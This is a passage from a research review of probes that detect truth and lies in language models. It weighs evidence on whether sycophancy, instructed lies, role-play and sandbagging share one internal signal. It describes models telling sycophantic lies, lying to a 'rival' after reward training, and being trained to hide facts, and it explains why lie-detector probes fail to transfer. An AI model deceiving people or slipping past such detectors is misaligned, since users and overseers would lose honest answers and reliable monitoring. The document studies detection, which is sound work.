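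Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of how well probes transfer between tasks. They trained logistic-regression probes on seven datasets of factual, biological, reading and mathematical questions. Their main results come from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and they checked them on two other small models. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and worked on each other's questions. The mathematics and biology probes were less similar to the rest.

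Calling these probes "orthogonal" overstates how different their directions are. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, and a value of 0.4 is far above that. Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the angle between probes, but a correlation of 0.59 means that cosine accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer, so much of the variation must have another source. Plain cosine is also a poor measure of how similarly two probes behave.

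Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report smaller cosines. They computed directions for school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, using fifty questions for each. Every pair had a cosine below 0.15 in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but the directions were partly aligned in Gemma-2-2B. The science direction failed on TruthfulQA, but on related exam subjects it picked the right answer 6 to 20 percentage points more often than taking the model's most probable answer did. Nearly perpendicular directions can apparently still transfer. The models are also very small, and Marks and Tegmark saw separate directions merge as models grew.

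### Why one probe for everything proves little

Azizian and colleagues' better evidence comes from training on several tasks at once. When they trained a probe on six of their datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. They also searched for the best weighted sum of the six single-task probes, but it too did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A more flexible detector that learned which of 16 small neural networks to use for each input did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

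Training on all seven datasets together nearly matched the specialised probes. Separate signals can produce this result, although Ying and colleagues took the similar success of a probe trained on all their datasets as evidence for a general direction. Suppose right and wrong answers in arithmetic differ only along the first axis of the activations, and those in geography only along the second. Probes trained on arithmetic and geography alone have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is useless on the other subject. Training on both gives (1, 1), which classifies both perfectly even though the two signals have nothing in common. This combined probe will fail on a third subject that uses the third axis. As this picture predicts, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets.

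Probes must therefore be tested on kinds of task absent from their training to show whether there is one signal or many, and the results of such tests conflict. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks, and the probes did badly on new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues trained probes on up to 41 datasets, and these averaged about 70% on new kinds of task. Six tasks may be too few to cancel out the misleading clues in each. A weak general signal may also account for the 70%, with task-specific signals accounting for most of the rest.

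### Kinds of deception

In all of these experiments the model answers questions as well as it can. Testing whether different lies have different mechanisms requires varying the deception, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues did in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise a deceptive instruction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also trained their probes to do.

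They first trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
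|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Single best probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |

Training a probe on the type of deception it was tested on helped most on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On one set of these questions, a generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697. On a game in which the model must convince the user of something false, the generic probe already scored 0.984, and matched training added almost nothing.

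The 0.797 is optimistic, because picking the best of 16 probes after seeing their scores favors probes that scored well by chance. The gain is not all luck, though. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the kinds, compared with about 3 expected if matching made no difference, and it beat the generic probe on 12.

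The case for 16 separate mechanisms is much weaker than the case for more than one. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 instructions produce a smaller set of directions for "deceptive intent", and they accept that their probes probably detect, in part, a signal of intent common to all 16. The probes may instead be detecting the role or tone that the instruction sets up.

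Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the lies themselves. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations from a collection called DolusChat, and tested them on four sets of lies that open models had told in other experiments. They read Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through its layers. Logistic regression gave these AUROC values:

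| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

No single depth or kind of training lie was best on every test. At 20% depth, training on exaggerations gave the best probe for the persuasion game, fabrications for hazardous multiple-choice answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. At 66%, fabrications were best for the persuasion game and omissions for both hazardous sets. For the user's gender, leaving out DolusChat was best at both depths.

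These results show only which training lies helped at which depth, and Moustafa and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance. The results don't establish at which layer a model represents omission, because the test lies are not sorted into omissions, fabrications and exaggerations. Training on a mixture of all three kinds was never best, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that variety helps. But all three kinds came from one collection, so the mixture may have kept any misleading clues in that collection.

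### How a probe can miss a shared signal

Moustafa and colleagues infer from the scores of 0.13 and 0.14 that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. This is a strong conclusion, and a much more ordinary explanation would also account for the scores.

Suppose an activation has just two entries. The first is a true signal of lying and is 1 higher for every lie than for an honest answer. The second tracks how much specific detail a reply contains. In the training data, the lies are elaborate inventions, so the second entry is 5 higher for lies. A difference-of-means probe therefore gets the weights (1, 5). In the test data, the lies are short denials of knowledge, so the second entry is 1 lower for lies. On average, the lies then score 4 lower than the honest answers (1 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −4), and the probe ranks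 them as more honest. Both datasets contain the shared signal, and a probe with weights (1, 0) would have worked on both.

Something like this is plausible for the hazardous questions. In the dataset of such denials that Al Zami and colleagues studied, denying knowledge was itself a strong sign of a lie, so any probe that tends to score denials as honest would rate these lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues say the gap between their training and test data probably contributed.

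Superficial differences between prompts can also make separate signals look shared. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen-2.5-1.5B's lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But every lie followed the same invitation to play "a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the invitation rather than the lie.

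Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. If a probe for falsity misses these statements, that is not evidence that misleading by omission and lying outright involve different intentions, because the probe doesn't measure intention.

### What would count as direct evidence

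A fairer transfer test would use training data in which truth varies independently of confounding concepts, as von Klinski and colleagues recommend. Lies and honest answers would then be equally long, equally confident and equally likely to follow a given instruction. Researchers would train a general probe on many kinds of lie, leave one out, and test on that. If the general probe failed on the missing kind but a probe trained on that kind did well at the same layer and token, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms, since the information would be present and only the general probe would have missed it. Natarajan and colleagues have evidence for the second condition. Probes trained directly on each of their ten test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, though some of that success may come from cues peculiar to the dataset.

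Even a perfect transfer test would not show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing his uncle's tips, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle trades on his own forecasts. Similarly, two probes can extract two different predictors of lying from a model that uses neither.

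Interventions could settle whether the mechanisms are separate, for example if removing one direction stopped a model from telling instructed lies but not sycophantic ones, and removing another did the reverse. Both results are necessary, because either one alone might only mean that one behaviour is easier to disrupt. Researchers would also have to check that each intervention left the model's general abilities intact, since a damaged model may lie less only because it follows instructions less well. Bao and colleagues leave open whether models use the truth directions they found, and Natarajan and colleagues describe as an open question the causal evidence separating each kind of deception from general intent.

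Two almost perpendicular directions can push a model towards the same behaviour, as they did in Luikham's steering tests, so measuring the angle between them can't replace such an experiment.

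## The case for many directions of differing generality

Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and narrow truth directions, in which case evidence for one kind doesn't conflict with evidence for the other. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some directions in a model's activations separate true from false in every domain, many do so in a few domains, and some do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a blend of these directions. It transfers to a new domain only to the extent that the blend contains directions that also work there. Whether or not a probe transfers, the model may therefore have both general and narrow directions.

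Almost any pattern of transfer fits some spectrum of generality, so the hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. It is specific only where Ying and colleagues try to identify particular directions, especially a general one that covers every kind of lie they tested.

### Five types of truth and a set of sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types. Definitional statements are true or false by the meaning of their words (a triangle has three sides), while empirical ones depend on facts about the world (water boils at 100°C at sea level). Logical statements concern what follows from what. Fictional statements describe events in a story, such as whether Peter Pan can fly, and ethical ones concern whether an action is wrong. Gemini-3-Pro wrote all but the ethical statements. It made the false versions by adding "not", changing a number or substituting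 a wrong name, so no single word identifies them as false. The researchers presented each statement as a reply from the model being tested, so that model did not choose to say any of them.

The sycophantic lies, by contrast, are answers that the model wrote. In each one, the model abandoned its first answer for that of a user who claimed to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor. Each lie is paired with an honest answer to a prompt that has the same question and biography, except that the user suggests the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that only detects agreement would fail on this set.

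Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the user on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when its original answer was uncertain or wrong. This could be a problem, because a model that abandons a guess may not represent its new answer as false. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. The results were much the same when they instead kept only questions it had originally answered correctly.

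They also used three existing sets of lies told to achieve a goal, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. In a tenth, more unusual set, true statements count as lies.

### Which probes transferred

Each probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. All of them scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own dataset, but their AUROC on other datasets varied widely:

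| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| A single truth type | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |
| A single truth type | Expectation-inverted set (true statements count as lies) | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted set | The truth types | about 0.28 |
| All ten datasets together | Each of the ten | close to the best single-dataset probe |

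Probes for the truth types also worked on most of the lies told for a goal.

A probe trained on sycophantic and sincere agreement separates the two almost perfectly, so the model's activations distinguish them. But probes transfer poorly between sycophancy and plain statements, in both directions. Part of this gap may come from the format, since a sycophantic reply only names a letter, as in "I believe the best answer is (D)", whereas most replies in the truth sets state a whole fact. A fairer comparison would include wrong letters that the model chose for reasons other than pleasing the user.

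The choice of layer may also matter. Ying and colleagues picked layer 33 because probes there transferred best among the truth types, but a different layer could be best for sycophancy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes can detect the truth of simple factual statements from early to middle layers. They succeed only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements about how many of five cities are in Germany.

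### True statements labelled as lies

Ying and colleagues built the expectation-inverted set to test whether probes track the truth or what the user expects to hear. They put each of Azaria and Mitchell's statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

If a model is asked to lie and says "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it has not lied under either Fallis's definition or the shorter rule, because it believes the statement. A lie detector that does not flag such statements is correct, so its low score on this set is not evidence against a shared signal.

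The AUROC of 0.55 is still odd, because a probe that detected only falsity would rank nearly every false statement above every true one and so score close to 0 on these reversed labels. With the usual labels, 0.55 becomes 0.45, so the probes could hardly tell true from false after this request.

The probes may have been reading a mixture of two signals. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for a false statement, and another is 1 for a statement that departs from what the user asked for. After a request for a fact, a false statement is (1, 1) and a true one is (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe weights both entries equally. After a request for dishonesty, a false statement is (1, 0) and a true one is (0, 1). Both now get the same score, so the probe does no better than chance, even though the first entry still perfectly separates false statements from true ones in both settings.

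An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how large this effect can be. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit always matches the required answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards to play this game, lied to the rival every time. For that model, the ally-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the model may simply have kept a copy of the bit from the prompt. The result still shows that one probe can get the truth almost exactly backwards while another reads it perfectly from the same activations.

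The reversed labels also prevent the jointly trained probe from doing well on all ten datasets by tracking only falsity. It must rank false statements as lies after a request for a fact, and true statements as lies after a request for dishonesty. In the example with two entries, the probe would have to put all its weight on departure from the request and none on falsity. Ying and colleagues call the jointly trained direction a domain-general truth direction, but a direction that ranks "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as a lie after a request for dishonesty is not a truth direction in the usual sense.

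### What post-training changes

Post-training may have caused some of the separation between sycophantic lies and plain falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on every truth type except the ethical one. On sycophantic lies, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for truth were also more alike in the base models.

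The Llama models showed this pattern clearly, but two Qwen models showed the drop in similarity only when the researchers penalised large weights in the probe much more heavily. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the probe is trained. Even 0.74 is a weak score, so post-training can't fully explain why probes for plain facts miss sycophantic lies.

The direction for plain facts seems to survive post-training almost unchanged. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained difference-of-means probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and used them to classify statements in the instruction-tuned version. On all six datasets, their accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the tuned model.

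The result was the opposite for refusal of harmful requests, which post-training is meant to strengthen. When Du and colleagues removed the tuned model's refusal direction, its refusal rate fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's refusal direction lowered it only to 95%.

Together, the two studies suggest that post-training leaves the factual direction where it was and moves the representation of sycophantic answers away from it. Sycophancy may acquire its own direction as training develops it, as refusal does, but this is a guess because neither study followed a model through training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but training could also have increased sycophancy in some other way and moved the activations as a side effect. Pandey disputes that the low transfer scores show separate mechanisms and attributes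 them to probes that overfit to the details of each task.

### What the weighted cosine explains

Ying and colleagues account for the pattern of transfer by the angles between probes. Their measure is the variance-weighted cosine from the first section, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the first section's example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) had a weighted cosine of 0.998 despite a plain cosine of −0.8. If the variance along the second axis is 1 instead of 0.01, that axis counts for more, and the weighted cosine falls to

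(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The correction makes a large difference because Llama's activations on these datasets vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Plain cosine similarity was near zero between definitional and empirical probes, which transfer almost perfectly, and also between sycophancy and definitional probes, which barely transfer.

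The weighted cosine's near-perfect prediction of transfer, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.56 for plain cosine, looks like a discovery about how models represent truth, but most of it follows from the mathematics. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive both quantities from a probe's signal-to-noise ratio s on the test data. This is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, then

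AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the best possible probe also separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine between that probe and the transferred one is close to s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1 the two formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and for s = 2 they give 0.92 and 0.71. Plotted against each other, the two quantities form almost a straight line.

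The weighted cosine is therefore another measure of how well a probe transfers, but it doesn't explain why. Computing it also requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can test the probe directly. The relationship isn't specific to truth, since it also held with an R² above 0.93 for classifying gender and for ordinary language benchmarks. It was weaker, with an R² of 0.79, when the comparison used difference-of-means probes.

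The R² for plain cosine similarity fell to 0.06 on the language benchmarks, which is another reason for caution about "nearly orthogonal" truth directions.

### Removing directions one at a time

A more direct way to find general and specific directions is to delete information from the activations and train new probes on what remains. Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from representations of text. It works as follows:

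1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every activation x its component along w, which leaves x − (w·x/|w|²)w. The probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat until no linear probe works.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ying and colleagues' version, Stratified INLP, has two main stages. It first trains on all the domains together and removes the directions it finds, which should be the general ones. It then trains on each domain separately to look for directions specific to that domain. Between these stages, they also remove directions shared by some domains but not others. The main text and the appendix give different totals for the directions removed before the final stage, 14 and more than 20.

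The first general direction classified statements and replies with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Most directions from the final stage were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

The number of directions depends on the method, so a high count doesn't show that the model stores truth many times over. LEACE, a later technique from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), makes the two classes' average activations equal, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label. For a two-way label such as true or false, it has to remove at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. INLP may need dozens of steps because each probe it trains captures only part of the difference between the classes.

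The domain-specific directions might not represent truth at all. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a model may contain misleading clues, and these could differ between datasets. A direction that works only on fictional statements may reflect how Gemini writes false sentences about fiction.

### Erasing one type of truth

LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It removes the component that correlates with the label, then undoes the rescaling. In symbols,

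r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W does the whitening, P picks out the component that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

Suppose activations have uncorrelated axes with variances of 100 and 1, and that true and false statements differ on average by (10, 1). LEACE first whitens the activations by dividing the axes by 10 and 1, which turns this difference into (1, 1). It then removes the component along (1, 1) and restores the original scale. This makes the two means equal, with an average squared change to an activation of about 50. Removing the component along (10, 1) without whitening would also make the means equal, but the average squared change would be about 99. LEACE makes the smallest change that equalizes the means, so it does less damage to other information.

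Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type, then retrained the probes and tested them on every domain. Scores on the erased type fell to chance, as the method intends. Elsewhere, probes still performed perfectly on their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. Which domains failed depended on the type erased.

Suppose that erasing definitional truth stops a probe for empirical statements from working on fictional ones. This would suggest that all three kinds of statement shared a direction, and that empirical and fictional statements each still have another direction of their own. Ying and colleagues take such failures as evidence for directions of intermediate generality.

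But this inference relies on a failed transfer to show that two domains have nothing left in common, and their main argument is that failed transfer doesn't show this. After the erasure, the domains might still share a direction that the new probe did not find.

In an appendix, they estimate how much the domains share. They imagine the activation space divided into parts, one for each possible group of domains. A probe trained on one domain can work on another only through parts that both use, and erasing a domain removes every part it uses. They then search for the smallest total capacity that roughly reproduces the observed scores. The solution gives the most capacity to parts shared by three to six domains, rather than to a part shared by all or to parts used by only one. The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of domains, so other divisions might fit nearly as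 well.

This estimate partly conflicts with the paper's main explanation of poor transfer. The main text says that probes fail because narrow training does not recover the general direction. The appendix concludes that some probes fail because there are many directions of differing generality, and that more varied training data would not fully fix the problem.

### Steering with general and specific directions

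Ying and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations along these directions changes what a model prefers to say. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as two people's names. For every question they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. They tried 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, which came from a different mix of datasets that did not include the expectation-inverted set.

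The specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. Both effects were larger when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11 respectively. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

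These changes are too small to flip answers reliably. The test also favoured the specific directions, because all the questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did. Steering a model while a user presses it to agree would be a better test of whether the general direction affects lying.

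Even so, the small gains are some evidence that the specific directions reflect more than wording. If a direction reflected only how Gemini phrases false sentences, there would be no obvious reason for it to make wrong answers to unrelated questions less likely.

### Whether joint training finds a general direction

A probe trained on all ten datasets works on all ten, which is the main evidence that they all share one direction. But a probe can also do this by adding up unrelated signals, as the earlier example of arithmetic and geography showed.

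Finding several general directions in succession doesn't rule out that each subject has its own separate directions. If arithmetic and geography each had five axes of their own, INLP could combine them in pairs, one from each subject, to produce five perpendicular directions that were each accurate on both subjects, even though the subjects shared no axis.

To explain why steering with the general direction works badly, Ying and colleagues suggest that probes may find universal directions as "superpositions of domain-specific ones", and that only the specific directions influence what the model writes. If so, the general direction is useful for monitoring, but the model does not use it. This is close to what proponents of separate mechanisms have argued.

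Leaving a whole type of lie out of the training data is a stronger test, because a sum of unrelated axes is useless on a type that uses none of them. It also gives a weak shared signal a fair chance to appear. Suppose that lies of each type differ from honest answers by 1 along a shared axis and by 3 along an axis of their own. Adding up the differences for n types gives a probe with a weight of n on the shared axis and 3 on each of the n separate axes. Its cosine with the shared axis is

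n/√(n² + 9n) = √(n/(n + 9))

The cosine similarity between the probe and the shared axis is 0.32 after training on one type of lie and 0.71 after training on nine. If the noise is equal in all directions, and the shared axis alone would give an AUROC of 0.92 on a new type of lie, the probe's AUROC would be 0.67 with one training type and 0.84 with nine. These values come from the formula Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the probe's mean scores for lies and honest statements, in standard deviations. Without a shared axis, the AUROC would stay at 0.5 however many training types were added.

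Researchers should therefore measure how performance on the type left out of training changes as the training data becomes more varied. Liu and colleagues found that it rises, as expected if the types share an axis, but they tested whether answers were correct, not whether the model was lying. For deception, *Rift* recommends training on one format and testing on another, which is a harder test than changing only the topic of the lies.

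The closest result to such a test in Ying and colleagues' study is an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies, from a detector trained only on truth types. A weak shared signal would produce a score like that, but so would a few incidental clues common to the training and test data. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a very broadly trained detector. Training on nine of their ten datasets and testing on the tenth would be more informative, provided the expectation-inverted set had its ordinary labels.

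## The case that some of these behaviours are not lies

Smith and colleagues doubt the usual assumption in studies comparing instructed lies with sycophancy or role-play, that the model knows its answer is false in each case. If a model that agrees with a user does not believe otherwise at that moment, it is not knowingly saying something false, and a lie detector has no lie to find. If a probe trained on instructed lies failed to flag such an answer, that would not be evidence about whether real lies share a mechanism.

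### Reflexes

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. A stick insect misleads predators with its body shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold, and would play differently if she expected a call. It can be hard to place a behaviour on this scale. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation.

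Sycophancy may be a habit of this kind. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suggest this as one reason their detectors did well on the kinds of lie they were trained on but much worse on others. A model with low confidence in its answer may switch to the user's because of how the question is worded, without any plan to mislead. In one sycophancy setting, they report 46% instability in the labels when GPT-5 rechecked them.

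Under the short rule, though, a reflexive answer is still a lie if the model takes it to be false. It isn't strategic deception, because the model has no plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears. The model may take that answer to be false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The comparison with the stick insect is therefore a better objection to calling sycophancy strategic than to calling it lying.

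Smith and colleagues also expect simple kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms. A detector might then catch every strategic lie but miss simple, reflexive deception, so poor transfer between the two would not be surprising.

### Changed beliefs

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough to make it stop. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so it was not lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

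This evidence isn't decisive. In the plain version, nobody had asked the model to role-play, so a merely obedient model could also have ignored a message about stopping the role-play. Smith and colleagues reject obedience as the explanation because plain instructions to be an obviously fictional character did not have the same lasting effect. But a model might be more obedient when an instruction is plausible.

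Other role-play prompts seem to produce fiction. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline, then assured the president that all was well. The model probably didn't believe there was a president to deceive. A low score from a lie detector could be correct for both roles, because the model playing Qwen may believe what it says and the model playing the agent may not be asserting anything.

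A sycophantic answer may be sincere if the user seems to know better. The users in Ying and colleagues' experiment claimed to be experts, and a reasonable listener gives an expert's opinion some weight. Suppose a model gives its own answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.6, the user's answer 0.2, and the other two 0.1 each. Suppose it also expects such an expert to be right 90% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the three wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the user's answer becomes

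(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.033) ≈ 0.87

The model would now be sincere in agreeing. If it had started with a probability of 0.97 for its own answer and 0.01 for each of the others, the user's answer would reach only 0.21, and agreeing would be a lie. Both cases meet Ying and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5 for the original answer. Real models may not weigh testimony like this, but a changed answer alone doesn't show that a model disbelieves what it says.

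A model trained to say something false may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. It may still believe the sky is blue, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned only to produce the words. They surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something. For most of the families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

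Researchers can try to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat it as fact. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) found that such beliefs can behave much like genuine knowledge but remain brittle when they contradict basic facts about the world. A researcher who wants a model to hold a false belief and then lie about it therefore has to check that the training instilled the belief.

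### Assistants as role-players

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make a more radical argument in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A language model continues a text in whatever way is plausible, and a chatbot's text begins by describing a helpful assistant, so the model plays that assistant as it would play any other character. They argue that there is no true voice behind the characters, so it makes little sense to attribute beliefs or intentions to the system literally. On this view, the system can neither deliberately deceive anyone nor make an honest mistake.

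They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer the questions and eventually name something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. A researcher who asks what a model "really" believed when it gave a false answer may be making the same mistake as a player who assumes the chatbot had chosen an object.

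Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish different kinds of false statement by how the system behaves:

- If regenerating the answer produces very different replies, the system is making things up.
- If the replies agree, the character may be sincere but misinformed. A model whose training data ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France as football's world champions.
- Stable replies may also come from a deceptive character, whose story changes with the listener. A model playing a crooked car dealer should lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

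On this account, we can therefore still ask whether these behaviours share a signal, but the signal would have to track whether the character believes what he says. A detector should flag the car dealer, who doesn't believe what he says, but not a sincere flat-earther.

The account was written mainly about base models and fits current assistants less well. Shanahan and colleagues say that post-training may start to break down the distinction between the system and its characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites later work by the philosopher David Chalmers that distinguishes merely playing a role from realising it. If post-training has made the assistant more than a role, it could have beliefs that the flat-earther lacks.

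### What would make an internal state a belief

Smith and colleagues adopt a view they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This works well for animals because their goals are fairly clear. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. A language model's goals are much less certain, and in a plain conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

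*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable language models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, though doing so was not necessarily useful with early models. Even so, according to the paper, a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They propose four criteria for when a representation counts as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

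- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read it in the same way whatever the subject, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it in deciding what to write. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model asked what to take out in the rain should become less likely to choose the umbrella.

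Requiring uniformity nearly makes a shared signal part of the definition of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracks truth separately for each subject has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Someone who insists on uniformity could therefore treat evidence for separate mechanisms as evidence that the model has no unified belief to contradict. But Herrmann and Levinstein present uniformity as a practical requirement, and they expect that better tools might find a useful form of it even where the simple directions differ.

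On Dennett's view, a model can have a belief without a dedicated representation of it, and perhaps deceive without a dedicated representation of deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one may result from its search for good moves. If deception worked like this, a probe could fail on genuine lies because the lies shared no signal for it to detect.

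### How much failed transfer this can explain

Suppose a share m of the answers labelled as lies are in fact sincere. A perfect lie detector would score those like honest answers, so its AUROC would be

(1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2

If 40% of the supposed lies were sincere, even a perfect detector would score only 0.8. Ying and colleagues' probes for plain facts scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Sincere answers could fully explain that score only if they made up 90% of the supposed lies. This is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that some of the labels are doubtful.

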